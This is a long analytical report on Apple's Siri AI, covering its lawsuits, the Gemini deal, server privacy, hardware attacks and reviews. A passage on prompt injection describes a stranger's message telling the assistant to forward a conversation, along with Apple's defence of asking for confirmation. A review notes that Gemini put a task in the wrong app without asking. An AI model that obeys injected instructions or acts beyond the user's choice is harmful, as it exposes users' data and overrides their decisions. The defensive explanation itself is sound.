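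The standard payment is $25 a phone, but it can rise to $95 or fall below $25 depending on how many people claim. Lake (2026), in *What is the Apple Siri settlement?*, reports an estimate by the newsletter TidBITS that payments would drop to $25 if people claimed for about 7 million phones and reach $95 if they claimed for 1.8 million. In November the buyers' lawyers told the court that claimants would probably get at least the full $61.06 that their experts had calculated.

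This sounds like full compensation only for buyers who claim. TidBITS's figures imply that about $175 million will be left after legal fees and other costs, enough to pay $61.06 each on fewer than 3 million phones, or about 8% of the total. If every buyer claimed, the $250 million would come to less than $7 a phone before fees.

A group of buyers objected that the settlement treated people with very different claims alike. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the missing Siri features were worth the same on every eligible phone, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 17 July. The deadline for claims is 21 December 2026, and no one will be paid before the judge considers final approval on 24 February 2027.

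Apple has not admitted wrongdoing, and the court has not decided whether the advertisements broke the law. Apple said it settled "to resolve claims related to the availability of two additional features", which makes the missing features sound minor.

Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, thought $25 was poor consolation for someone who had bought an $800 phone because of features that never arrived, but he said he didn't know what a fair remedy would be. He wrote that a longer return period wouldn't help much, because after several months most buyers no longer have their old phone.

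### The shareholders' lawsuit

Eric Tucker, an Apple shareholder, filed a separate case in June 2025. The shareholders accuse Apple of understating how long the new Siri would take, which they say hurt iPhone sales and the share price. GigaLaw's *Shareholders Sue Apple for Overstating Progress on AI Features* put the alleged losses at potentially hundreds of billions of dollars, about a thousand times the buyers' settlement. The shareholders would have to show how much of the fall in the share price was due to Siri. The case also covers Apple's compliance with a court order about its App Store (MacRumors, *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Fraud Claims Over Siri AI, Epic Compliance*, 2026).

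On 25 February 2026, Apple asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the two Siri features would take longer than expected, according to Channel Africa's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*. Both sides had finished their written arguments on the request by August. The buyers' settlement does not resolve this case.

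Federighi's account matters more in the securities fraud case than in the buyers' case. Securities fraud generally requires proof that a company knew its statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true, so his claim that Apple was highly confident in June 2024 would be a strong defence if the evidence supports it. But an advertisement can mislead buyers even if the company believes it.

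### High standards or premature advertising

Federighi and Joswiak presented the delay as proof of Apple's standards. Apple had software that worked some of the time and chose not to release it. Joswiak told Stern that customers would have been more disappointed by a product with an unacceptable error rate, and that he would make the same decision again.

This is a convincing defence of the March 2025 decision. Two months earlier, Apple was forced to switch off its news summaries because they produced false headlines, and an unreliable assistant with access to people's messages could have harmed them more directly. The delay was embarrassing and expensive, and Apple could have avoided some of the embarrassment by releasing the first version as a beta, as it had with other Apple Intelligence features, and letting users discover the errors.

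But Apple applied the standard to the release and not to the advertisements. When it began promoting the new Siri with the iPhone 16, its December target was about three months away and the software still wasn't reliable enough to ship. Ulanoff noted that Apple doesn't usually demonstrate products unless it is certain it can deliver them on schedule. Federighi seemed to concede the point when he said Apple would not announce another date until the new version was working well enough inside the company.

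His other replies were weaker. He told Stern that the missing Siri features had taken up only 4% of the 2024 presentation. But presentation time is a poor measure of importance, and MacRumors counted personal context and onscreen awareness among the most anticipated Siri upgrades. He also complained that people seemed to have expected a chatbot, which Apple had never promised, but the buyers who sued wanted the abilities Apple had described and advertised.

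In the same interview Federighi made much the same case for unnoticed AI that Ternus would make in 2026. He said that people sometimes use Apple Intelligence without realising it, "and that's our goal." The iPhone 16 campaign is hard to reconcile with that goal, because Apple had given its AI a brand name, put it at the top of a web page and used it to sell phones. The campaign also fits poorly with Ternus's remark in spring 2026 that "we never think about shipping technology."

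Apple had a commercial reason to promote the upgrade loudly, because people don't replace a working phone for a feature they won't notice. In their complaint, as quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple's $250 million Siri settlement just got approved, here's who gets paid*, buyers accused Apple of using the excitement to "convince consumers to upgrade at a premium price point". If the 5.5% estimate is even roughly right, the promise of AI that people would notice was worth a lot of money.

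Apple was right not to release the first version of the Siri upgrade, but wrong to advertise it. The advertising counts against Ternus's claim that Apple's AI improves products without drawing attention to itself, because millions of people heard about this AI long before they could use it. It is weaker evidence about whether unnoticed AI is a good aim, since Apple wasn't pursuing that aim when it ran the campaign. Ternus worked in hardware and was not in charge of Siri or its marketing. But he also put AI at the centre of an iPhone launch in September 2026, although this time Apple released the assistant in the same month.

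## Siri rebuilt on Google's Gemini models in 2026

On 12 January 2026, ten months after Apple postponed the new Siri, Apple and Google announced that Google would help build it. Their four-sentence joint statement (Google, 2026) describes a "multi-year collaboration" under which the next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology." Those models would help run future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalised Siri due that year. Apple had decided "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation available.

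The companies ended their January statement by promising that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for answering requests on servers without keeping the data. AppleInsider took this to mean that Google would not get Apple users' data, but the companies had promised slightly less, since they didn't say who would own the servers. In June, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute into Google's data centres. The promise was still literally true, although the system no longer ran only on Apple's own machines.

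### What Apple gets from Google

Apple and Google did not disclose the terms of their deal, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026). Bloomberg had reported in late 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year. Apple also agreed to pay iPhone buyers $250 million over the delayed Siri, which equals about three months of payments at that rate.

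The figure of 1.2 trillion parameters also comes from press reports. According to The Keyword's summary, those reports describe a version of Gemini tuned for Apple. Apple's article on its 2026 models gives the sizes of the two that run on devices but not of the three that run on servers.

It is also unclear whether "based on" means that Apple runs a copy of Gemini or that it used Gemini to train its own models. Apple describes all five models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and says they shared a common starting point before it specialised each one. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* says the server models are Apple models refined with data from Google's frontier models, not Gemini models themselves. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes the whole family as distilled from unspecified Gemini models.

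Distillation means training one model to imitate another's predictions, as Apple did with its 2025 on-device model. Suppose the larger model rates "lands" as 70% likely to be the next word and "arrives" as 25% likely. The smaller model learns to give the same percentages, which contain more information than the single word that came next. Apple's on-device models must have come from something like this process, because a phone can't run a model with the reported 1.2 trillion parameters. That figure might describe a model that Apple runs on a server, the model that the others learned from, or both.

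Google's part in training the models doesn't give it access to users' requests, because running a finished model sends nothing back to the company that made it. Whether Google could see a request depends on whose machine runs the model and how well the system protects the data there.

### What Apple released

Apple presented Siri AI on 8 June and released it on 14 September with iOS 27. The announcement by Apple (2026) covers the three abilities missing since 2024: personal context, onscreen awareness and actions inside apps.

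Apple also added many features that it hadn't promised in 2024. Siri AI can look up current information on the web and answer follow-up questions. When it drafts an email, it can copy the punctuation and tone that the user normally uses with that recipient. The camera has a Siri mode that can estimate the nutritional content of a meal or help friends split a bill. There is also a separate Siri app that is more or less a chatbot, which Federighi said in 2025 Apple had never promised. The app stores past conversations and syncs them between devices through iCloud.

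Apple released Siri AI as a beta, first in English, and added more languages on 26 October. It runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and every iPhone 16 or later model. Everyone who still has a phone covered by the buyers' settlement can therefore now use it, unless they live somewhere Apple has withheld it.

Apple said in June that Siri AI would not be available in China until the company had dealt with regulatory requirements. In the European Union, Siri AI would work on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset but not, at first, on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. Apple said it was looking for a solution that preserved users' privacy and security. The likely obstacle is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which gives Apple extra duties for its iPhone and iPad operating systems but not for the Mac's.

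### How Siri AI handles a request

Suppose a user's mother has sent this message: "Landing Friday 6:40 pm, flight 283. Can you bring the car? My knee is still bad." The user says, "When does Mum land? Put it in my calendar." Apple has publicly described the main parts of Siri AI but has not published a complete account of how it would process a request like this. The table separates what Apple has documented from the most likely explanation of the rest.

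| Step | Documented by Apple | Likely, but not documented |
|---|---|---|
| Find the message | The search index works entirely on the device | The phone matches "Mum" to a contact and looks for her messages about a flight |
| Choose a model | Models run on the device and on Private Cloud Compute | The phone can handle a short, clear message itself and sends harder cases to a server |
| Interpret the message | Apple Intelligence identifies the data that the model needs | If a server does the work, it receives the whole message |
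| Add the event | The set of tools for acting in apps works on the device | The model supplies a title, date and time, and the phone passes them to the calendar |

Before any of this, the user's speech has to be turned into text. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* explains that Siri's settings show whether this happens on the device. If it doesn't, the recording goes to Apple's servers, which don't store it unless the user has agreed to help improve Siri.

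The phone then searches the Spotlight index, which records where words and items appear so that the phone doesn't have to read through every message each time. Apple says developers at other companies can connect their apps to Spotlight too. If the mother had sent her message through an app that isn't connected, Siri AI wouldn't find it this way.

A program that Apple calls the system orchestrator coordinates the work, using the index, the models and the App Toolbox, the set of tools for acting in apps. Apple hasn't published the rules for choosing a model. The example needs only one message and one calendar entry, so the request may well be processed entirely on the phone. But Apple reserves its most capable server model, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, for complex reasoning and for tasks in which the AI uses tools. Finding a message and then adding an event is a small task that uses tools, so the request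 could also be sent to Google's data centre.

If the request does go to a server, the phone can leave out nearly all of the user's messages. It would probably still send the entire relevant message, including private details such as the remark about the bad knee, because a search finds whole messages rather than individual facts.

The user might also ask whether the flight is on time. Apple's privacy text says that Apple Intelligence can search the web when it needs current information, and a search for flight 283 has to include the flight number. For some other lookups, Apple uses private information retrieval, which fetches an entry from a database without revealing which entry the phone wanted. In a simple version, the phone wants the second of three entries, 12, 30 and 45. It encrypts the list 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the server, which multiplies each entry by the matching encrypted number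 and adds the results:

0 × 12 + 1 × 30 + 0 × 45 = 30

As in landmark search, the server does this without decrypting anything, so the position of the 1 stays hidden from it. Apple's examples are ready-made pictures and custom emoji, so there is no reason to assume that flight searches get the same protection.

To add the event, the model has to convert "Friday" into a date, which depends on when the mother wrote, and "6:40 pm" into a start time. Ordinary software can then create the calendar entry. If the model misreads the day, the calendar will accept the wrong date because it has no way to compare the entry with the message.

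Actions also carry a security risk called prompt injection. A stranger could send a message containing an instruction, such as "forward this conversation to the following address", and the model might follow it as though it came from the user. In *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, Crosley describes a defence that Apple explained to developers. Before running an action, the system uses information about the action and the current situation to decide whether to ask the user for confirmation. If the user declines, the action does not run. Developers can also require the user to unlock the phone first. Apple sets a minimum level of protection for some actions, which developers can raise but not lower.

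Asking for confirmation only before risky actions is a sensible compromise for AI that users shouldn't have to think about. People would soon stop reading confirmations if one appeared for every calendar entry, but most would want to be asked before Siri AI forwarded their messages. The defence works only if the system correctly judges which actions are risky.

### Whose servers run the models

Of Siri AI's three server models, AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs in Google's data centres, and the other two run on Apple's servers, which use its own chips.

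By Apple's measurements, Cloud Pro's extra capability is useful but modest. Graders' overall satisfaction with text answers was roughly 10% higher for Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud, and its advantage in mathematics was 14%. Apple didn't publish a figure for tasks that use tools, which are a major reason for having the model.

Google's servers isolate programs with confidential computing hardware. Intel's version, TDX, encrypts the memory of a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) with a key that stays inside the processor. The software that runs the physical server can't read that memory. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell chips protect the data while the model works on it, and that Google's Titan chip helps ensure that the server started up with the right software.

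Apple says that it doesn't rely on these technologies alone, and it describes several additions:

- Apple treats the host software and the firmware (the built-in software of the chips) as part of the system that must meet its privacy requirements, so it plans to open them to inspection too.
- A permanent record lists every piece of Google hardware in the system, which makes it harder for someone to slip in a doctored server.
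- For any component that could leak user data if someone compromised it, two companies' hardware must independently vouch for the software.
- A separate virtual machine, cut off from outside input, holds the keys.

As on Apple's own servers, the user's device rejects any software that Apple hasn't approved.

At a conference in June, Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, described a scale for such systems (Converge Digest, *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers*, 2026). At level 0, users depend on a company's policies. Level 1 adds software that auditors can examine, and level 2 adds public verification and anonymous access. Level 3 adds defences against tampered hardware and against side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect evidence such as how long a calculation takes. The scale is useful for comparing services, but Apple wrote it, and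 its top level closely matches the protections Apple says it has built.

### Whether Google can see requests or train on them

Google supplies the building, the electricity and the machines, but if the system works as Apple describes, Google can't read the mother's message. The phone encrypts the message so that only software Apple has approved can decrypt it, and it stays encrypted in the server's main memory while the model works on it. To read it, someone at Google would have to defeat the hardware protections or exploit a flaw in the approved software.

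The protections that stop Google from reading Siri requests also stop it from training its models on them. The contract between Apple and Google may also forbid such training, but the companies haven't published it.

Apple may record a request's approximate size, how long it took and which features it used, but not its content or who made it. Apple also collects statistics about the content that Apple Intelligence processes from people who have agreed to share analytics, and says it uses privacy-preserving techniques to do so.

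Husain and Nguyen, whose experiment showed that an approved program could secretly keep data, point out that the arrangement with Google may make attacks harder because it uses hardware from several independent companies. But users must now trust Intel, Nvidia and Google as well as Apple, including all of their firmware and supply chains.

### Attacks on confidential computing hardware

Confidential computing is weakest against people who can physically reach the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD servers. They built a device from parts costing less than $1,000, placed it between a processor and its memory, and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. The processors always encrypted the same value at the same memory address in the same way, so the researchers could tell when a value repeated. From enough repetitions,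 they recovered secret keys.

Some of those keys were the ones Intel's processors use to sign attestations. With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The researchers showed that the attack could undermine Nvidia's protections too. In 2025, other teams attacked servers that use older memory, one of them with equipment costing about $50. Intel and AMD regard physical attacks like these as outside what their products promise to prevent.

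Apple's additions should help against a stolen Intel key, because an attacker's own machine wouldn't be in the hardware record and a second company's hardware would also have to verify it. The additions are less certain to stop someone who attaches a device to a genuine server inside Google's data centre. That person would need to get past physical security and couldn't easily choose whose requests reached the server, so the danger to any one user is small. Data centre staff, or a government with the power to enter the building, would be best placed to try.

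Flaws can also appear without any physical access. On 11 August 2026, Google Cloud announced a vulnerability in Intel TDX firmware and said work to address it was under way. The short notice didn't mention Apple's servers, so it isn't evidence that anyone's requests were at risk. Still, the vulnerability supports Apple's decision not to depend on TDX alone.

### What outsiders can verify

Apple has promised researchers the same depth of access to the Google-based servers as to its own. It plans to publish all the software that runs on them, provide research tools, and let some researchers work with live servers in a research mode. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say that Apple and Google also developed open-source host software for the system so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

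In June, Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during the summer preview, so people who tested Siri AI early may have used the servers before all of them were in place. Apple also promised to update its security guide and announce details of the research programme later in the year. None of the chapter titles that ConductAtlas later recorded for the guide mentions Google, although the chapters themselves may.

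The independent checks also predate Apple's announcement of the expansion. The auditor's report from Apple (2026) covers a period that ended on 30 April, and Dittmar and colleagues finished testing Private Cloud Compute in March. Both are useful evidence about Apple's own servers, but they can't establish that Google's work as Apple says.

Researchers can match published source code to the program on the server only if the build is reproducible. *They don't care about this* (2026) examined 115 confidential computing projects and interviewed 12 developers, and found that most projects lacked reproducible builds. The same weakness, which Dittmar and colleagues had found in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, is therefore common in the field.

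Users can check a little of this themselves. In the privacy settings, they can turn on the Apple Intelligence Report, which lists the requests their device has sent to Private Cloud Compute and can export them as a file. Apple's description of the report doesn't mention any label for requests that went to Google's data centres. Apple seems to want its supplier, like its AI, to go unnoticed. Its privacy text for Apple Intelligence, dated the day of the release, doesn't mention Google, and neither does the press release that introduced Siri AI. Apple did disclose Google's role in its technical articles, but few iPhone owners read those.

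### ChatGPT and other outside assistants

Apple is much more explicit when a request leaves its own system. Since the early releases of Apple Intelligence, users have been able to send questions to ChatGPT, outside the protections of Private Cloud Compute. By iOS 26, the option covered Siri, writing help, image creation and questions about what is in the camera's view. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, written before iOS 27, says the option is off by default and that users are asked before it shares any of their information.

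Users of iOS 26 could avoid most of these questions. According to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, they could turn off the confirmation, or skip it by beginning a request with "Ask ChatGPT". Apple still asked before sending a photo or file.

Siri AI is stricter: users can't turn off the confirmation, and OpenAI tells them to ask explicitly for ChatGPT before they send a prompt, photo or file. They can use ChatGPT without an OpenAI account. If they sign in, OpenAI applies their account settings and its privacy policies, and they can save requests to their ChatGPT history. The Apple Intelligence Report also lists requests that go to outside assistants, so users can check what was sent where.

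Apple had intended from the start to offer more than one outside assistant, but according to 9to5Mac, it never added the others it wanted, such as Google's Gemini. In June 2026, shortly before Apple's conference, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report about a new system called Extensions. Any AI company could connect its assistant by adding support for Extensions, so Apple wouldn't need a separate deal with each company.

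Extensions did arrive, since OpenAI instructs Siri AI users to set up ChatGPT through them. In *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app*, Biswas switched from Siri to ChatGPT inside Apple's new app and thought ChatGPT finally felt at home there, despite some frustrating quirks. It is less clear whether Claude and Gemini are also available through Extensions.

If Gemini becomes available as an outside assistant, iPhone owners will have two ways to use Google's AI, with different consequences for their privacy. When Siri AI answers a question with AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model runs on Google's machines, but the design prevents Google from reading the question. The same question sent to Gemini as an outside assistant would go to Google under Google's own terms.

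## How Siri AI has performed since its release

After installing iOS 27, people had to join a waitlist in the settings to get the Siri AI beta. TechRadar's *Siri AI vs ChatGPT*, published four days after the release, describes a short wait before the new assistant installed automatically. Stinson (2026) reported in *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* that Siri AI was still a beta on 9 November, with no date for a full launch. Anyone who dislikes it can return to the older assistant by turning Siri off and on again and choosing Siri Classic.

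This is more considerate than how Apple introduced Enhanced Visual Search, which it switched on without asking. It also means that everyone who uses Siri AI has had to think about AI at least once, so it is fair to test Ternus's claim by whether they can stop thinking about it afterwards. The waitlist also affects the evidence, because people who apply for a beta are probably keener on new technology than the ordinary users Apple says it has in mind.

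The technology journalist David Pogue tested Siri AI with 125 requests in the week of its release. He called it a "life changer" that could replace most Google searches and most conversations with ChatGPT or Claude. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agreed that it works well and mentioned some surprising successes and a few failures. The failures mainly showed that Siri AI needs to connect to more apps, including Apple's own Health. If "a few" means five, 96% of the requests succeeded. But Pogue chose the requests himself after growing more enthusiastic about the beta over the summer, and a newcomer might get worse results.

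### General questions

Before Siri AI, Siri offered to pass almost any interesting question to ChatGPT, according to TechRadar. The site's reviewer gave Siri AI five tasks that he normally gave ChatGPT's voice mode. It did better than he expected, and he started using Siri again. Five tasks are too few to rank the two assistants, but his return to Siri matters because Siri AI would fail Ternus's test if people kept opening a rival chatbot instead.

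Much of Siri AI's appeal seems to be convenience. *The New Siri AI*, a blog post written during the summer beta, says its author now takes trivia questions to Siri AI first because the answers are good enough and calling up Siri is much quicker than opening the ChatGPT app. Cult of Mac (2026), which tested the first beta in June, thought Siri AI's intelligence wouldn't shock anyone who had used a chatbot. Sparky Media found that the same early version could give the Dodgers' latest result, their next game and the next day's pitcher. The reviewer thought classic Siri would have offered a web search.

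Siri AI does less well at harder work. Viticci, who later reviewed iOS 27 for MacStories, spent his first couple of weeks with the beta trying to use Siri AI in place of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and decided this was the wrong approach. In a passage quoted in *Siri AI Beta* (2026), he put the leading AI labs in "a completely different league" but found the new Siri dramatically better at typical Siri tasks. Few iPhone owners want their phone to write software, so the comparison with the leading labs weakens Ternus's case less than it might seem to.

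For TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android*, another reviewer gave Siri AI and Google's Gemini the same prompts during the first six weeks of the beta. The headline credits Apple with understanding what most people want from AI. The reviewer used Gemini every day and was puzzled at first that Siri AI offered no way to pick a model. That omission is one of the product's clearest examples of Ternus's idea, because with a menu of models, people would have to judge which kind of AI their question needs, and most have no basis for doing so.

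### Questions about the user's own data

Ternus claims a particular advantage here, because a person's whole life is on their phone. Several reviewers had good results. Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, asked for the dates and location of an upcoming holiday, and Siri AI found both in her email within seconds. With the booking open on screen, she asked about transport from the airport. Siri AI found a group chat message where a friend had confirmed that the resort's transfer was free.

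*Siri Successes and Failures* (podfeet, 2026) is a podcaster's log of the assistant's behaviour. The podcaster was recording a video about an app called Blip and couldn't remember having donated to it. In a second or two, Siri AI found a thank-you email from July 2025 and a completed reminder to donate. On another day it found the pickup time for an Apple order and added a link to the email. Apple demonstrated these kinds of errand in 2024, and they now work on users' own phones.

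The failures are harder to spot than a refusal would be. One Reddit user, whom Stinson quotes, asked Siri AI for the remaining items on a shopping list and discovered at home that it had omitted some. Repeating the request produced the same incomplete answer, so the fault was probably consistent rather than random. The partial list looked complete, so the user had no reason to doubt it in the shop. When Cult of Mac repeated three of Apple's demonstrations with the tester's data, nearly everything worked, but Siri AI dated one event six years too early. A date that was wrong by one day might have caused more trouble because it would have been harder to notice.

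Techlicious tested the July beta for a couple of weeks and saw no invented answers, but found that Siri AI couldn't access call history or older reminders. Siri AI can also take time to become useful because the phone has to index its contents first. *Siri AI Hands On*, another early test, reports that this took a little over a week. Someone who gets a poor answer on the first evening may not try Siri AI again after it has improved.

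Showing an advantage over rival assistants requires a direct comparison, which Android Authority made in June using the beta. Siri AI found a lunch invitation in the tester's messages, drafted a reply and scheduled the lunch on the first attempt. Gemini, on an Android phone, couldn't find the message even though its connection to the messages app was on. The tester then emailed an invitation, and Gemini couldn't find that either, despite several attempts.

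A single trial like this proves little. If each assistant succeeded at such a task 70% of the time, Siri AI would succeed and Gemini would fail in 21% of trials (0.7 × 0.3), so two equally good assistants could easily produce this result. Gemini's repeated failures are stronger evidence, but they point to a fault in that setup as much as to a general weakness. A proper test would put the same few hundred emails and messages on both phones and ask both assistants the same questions many times.

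The tests support Ternus's claim that Siri AI can use personal data well enough to be worth asking, which is new for Siri. They don't show that nobody else can do the same, which he also claimed. Cult of Mac considered the assistant's private access to a person's whole digital life unique, but added that some would call it an anticompetitive advantage. If so, the advantage would come partly from Apple's control of the iPhone rather than from better AI.

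### Actions in several apps

The most favourable comparison since the release concerns carrying out tasks in apps. In *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, Singh (2026) used an iPhone and a Google Pixel side by side in India, expecting Gemini to win easily. Siri AI could list, add and manage tasks in TickTick, a to-do app he had used for years, and he didn't have to name the app each time. It also added groceries to his basket in Blinkit, a delivery service. When he asked Gemini to add a task to TickTick, it put the task in Google Tasks instead, without asking him first.

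Singh didn't count his attempts, and he warned that readers elsewhere might have the opposite experience. In North America, Gemini works with services such as Instacart, for groceries, and Zillow, for property, but he uses almost none of the outside apps it supports. He found Gemini excellent within Google's own services. Apple's staff in India had worked closely with local developers to connect their apps, and his result may depend more on that work than on the quality of either company's model.

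Siri AI sometimes fails partway through a series of actions. In June, Sparky Media asked the beta to find an email about some shirts, without naming the shop, and to turn the receipt into a note, and it did both. Sparky Media then asked it to set a reminder about solar panels and attach a link to a note. The reminder appeared without the link, and some other requests stalled.

Inconsistency is a bigger problem for unnoticed AI than a fixed limit. On long walks, podfeet asks Siri to send messages through Telegram. This usually works, but Siri has lately begun to reply that it can't send a Telegram, and podfeet wondered whether it had confused the app with a Western Union telegram. People would soon learn not to ask if Siri AI never supported the app. When a request usually works but sometimes fails, they have to pay the attention Apple wants to spare them, because they must check the result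 every time.

Some of Siri AI's interruptions are deliberate. When the reviewer in *Siri AI Hands On* dictated a text, the assistant asked whether to send it through Apple's Messages or Meta's Messenger. Answering takes a few seconds, but that is better than what Gemini did, which was to choose the wrong to-do app without asking. The security checks are less successful. Siri AI sometimes told podfeet to unlock the iPhone before it would create a reminder, although the podcaster was wearing an unlocked Apple Watch and could find no pattern in the demands. Apple lets the system weigh the situation before it runs an action, so there may well be a rule behind them, but the demands still feel like a fault to a user who can't work it out.

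### Timers, lights and garage doors

Siri AI seems to have made Siri worse at some of its simplest tasks. In *Siri is broken*, the programmer davep (2026) writes that he used to be able to lift his watch and set timers and reminders almost instantly. Ten days after the release, the same requests took about 20 seconds when they worked, and more often they failed. Sometimes he got a message that his main device wasn't available, which suggests the watch now needs the phone for work it used to do alone. That would explain both the delay and the failures.

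The log by podfeet describes a similar problem with a garage door. The spoken command used to start opening it within a few seconds. Now the command takes 5 to 10 seconds to even reach Apple's smart-home system, and nothing happens unless podfeet holds the watch's button down for a full second after speaking. Other people complained on Reddit that Siri AI wouldn't turn on their lights or read out messages while the phone was locked.

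Persaud thought Siri AI was a huge upgrade overall, though she ranked it below Gemini. She had trouble even getting a response from the right device. Siri sometimes showed that it was listening and then went silent, and her phone sometimes answered when she was speaking to her watch, even from another room. The second problem is older than Siri AI, but she found that Google's devices were better at detecting which one she was talking to.

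These complaints matter because timers and lights were the part of Siri that people could already use without thinking. Classic Siri's fixed commands suited those tasks well. Someone who has to wait for a lamp to turn on notices the assistant. Better answers about holiday bookings don't make up for this if the same person asks for the lights ten times as often.

Siri AI interprets even basic requests more flexibly than before. Techlicious asked the beta to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms were set around that time. Siri AI named two, for 7:33 and 7:36, and turned both on when the tester referred to them as "those". Viticci could set several timers with one command. The new weakness is mainly in how quickly and reliably Siri AI carries out simple requests, which should be easier to fix than a lack of understanding.

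It's impossible to say how common the failures are, because people post on Reddit when something goes wrong but rarely write about features that work. Apple is also fixing faults. podfeet reported that opening an old conversation brought up windows from unrelated apps, but the bug was gone by 30 October, with macOS 27.2. Other problems remained in early December, when MacRumors still spent part of a podcast episode on them.

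### Languages, regions and devices

Many iPhone owners can't use Siri AI. In June, Apple ruled out launching it in China and on iPhones in the European Union for the time being. In October, Apple added languages including Spanish, French, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean. French support helps iPhone owners in Montreal, but it won't help those in Paris until Apple allows Siri AI on iPhones in the EU.

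Official support for a language also doesn't guarantee that the software can understand everyone who speaks it. Some of the Reddit users in Stinson's report complained that Siri AI failed to register commands from people with particular accents. People who have to repeat themselves will notice the AI, even if it works smoothly for others.

The other barrier is the age of people's phones. In June AARP, the American organisation for older people, pointed out that iOS 27's most exciting features need newer iPhones. The basic iPhone 15 can't run Siri AI, even though the phone was only three years old when Siri AI came out.

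### Habit, trust and sales

Ternus wants people to forget that a feature uses AI, but Siri's long record of disappointment has led some reviewers to forget to use the feature itself. Snell thinks the new assistant is good but struggles to remember to use it because he has trained himself not to. In *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, Christoffel (2026) says that for years he relied on Siri only for reminders, timers, music and messages in the car. He expects that people will need time to treat it as their first choice.

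This also makes adoption difficult to measure. Installing iOS 27 doesn't switch on Siri AI, so the number of phones running the update is a poor measure of how many people use Siri AI. The number of people who switched it on would include those who tried it briefly and went back to Siri Classic. A better measure would be how many people still use it weekly after three months, and for what. The first users won't reach that point until mid-December.

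Stinson called Siri AI's access to personal data "borderline invasive" and pointed readers to settings that restrict it. That is one journalist's opinion, and it has no bearing on whether Private Cloud Compute works. But a person who restricts Siri AI's access to messages and mail also removes most of what makes it better than a chatbot. Apple therefore needs to keep its privacy promises and convince people that it does, or they won't use the features that rely on personal data.

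iPhone sales are a poor guide to what buyers think of Siri AI. Apple released its first folding phone in the same season, which gave people a very different reason to buy. Owners of an iPhone 15 Pro or any iPhone 16 got the assistant free, so the people who wanted it most may have had no need for a new phone. The consumer survey in the buyers' lawsuit did put a price on the upgrade, but it concerned features that Apple had advertised and not delivered.

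Background features may sell even fewer phones, because rivals have them too. Before Siri AI came out, the British consumer group Which? compared AI features on phones from Apple, Samsung and Google. All three reduced background noise in videos well, with similar results. Apple's search for a particular moment in a video worked very well, and no rival had it at the time. When the testers removed unwanted objects from 18 photos, Samsung's Galaxy S25 Ultra left the fewest distracting flaws. These tools are useful and need little thought, but a buyer would hardly choose a phone because of them.

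### A more agent-like Siri in 2027

Siri AI may soon do more without being asked. On 8 November MacRumors relayed a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, who had been told that Apple could make Siri work "more like an agent" as early as 2027. Apple hasn't confirmed the plan or the date. MacRumors compared Siri AI unfavourably with OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which are always on and act on their own initiative.

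The present version already does a little of this. When podfeet called a Las Vegas hotel to change a reservation, the iPhone, unprompted, found the confirmation number in an email and displayed it in large type while the call was still ringing. It also offered to read the number aloud to the hotel. This may be the best example of unnoticed AI in all these reviews, and it was also very safe, since a wrong number would only have made the caller glance at the screen needlessly.

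Acting without a request is much riskier than offering information. The assistant has to work out whether the user wants something done and roughly what it is, and because most messages call for no action, even a small error rate produces many unwanted actions. Suppose a phone receives 200 messages and notifications a day, and its owner would want the assistant to act on four of them. If the assistant acted correctly on 95% of those four and wrongly on 2% of the other 196, it would take 3.8 useful actions and 3.9 unwanted ones a day, so about half of its actions would be mistakes. To get down to one unwanted action every ten days, it would have to cut the 2% error rate to about 0.05%.

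People would also find these errors harder to excuse. Someone who asks Siri to send a message is waiting for the result and can correct it, or may blame their own wording. If the assistant acts unprompted, the user may learn of an error only from its consequences, such as a puzzled reply from a friend or a missing dinner booking. They then have to find out what the assistant did before they can undo it, and they will probably watch it closely afterwards.

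Asking only before risky actions, as Siri AI already does, would be more practical than asking before every action. If Apple had the assistant ask every time, the owner in the example would get nearly eight questions a day, half of them about things they didn't want.

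## Objections to Apple's AI strategy and Apple's replies

Apple's strategy could be wrong even if Siri AI is a good assistant. Critics complain that Apple was late, relies on a competitor's models, spends too little on computing, and has privacy rules that keep other companies out. Some of the best replies come from journalists and analysts, because Apple tends to respond by talking about its products.

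### Whether unnoticed AI is an excuse for being late

In June 2025, three months after Apple postponed the new Siri, Federighi said Apple's goal was AI that users don't notice. Ternus made much the same case the following spring, when Apple still hadn't released the new Siri. The timing makes it easy to suspect that Apple adopted this principle because it lacked impressive AI.

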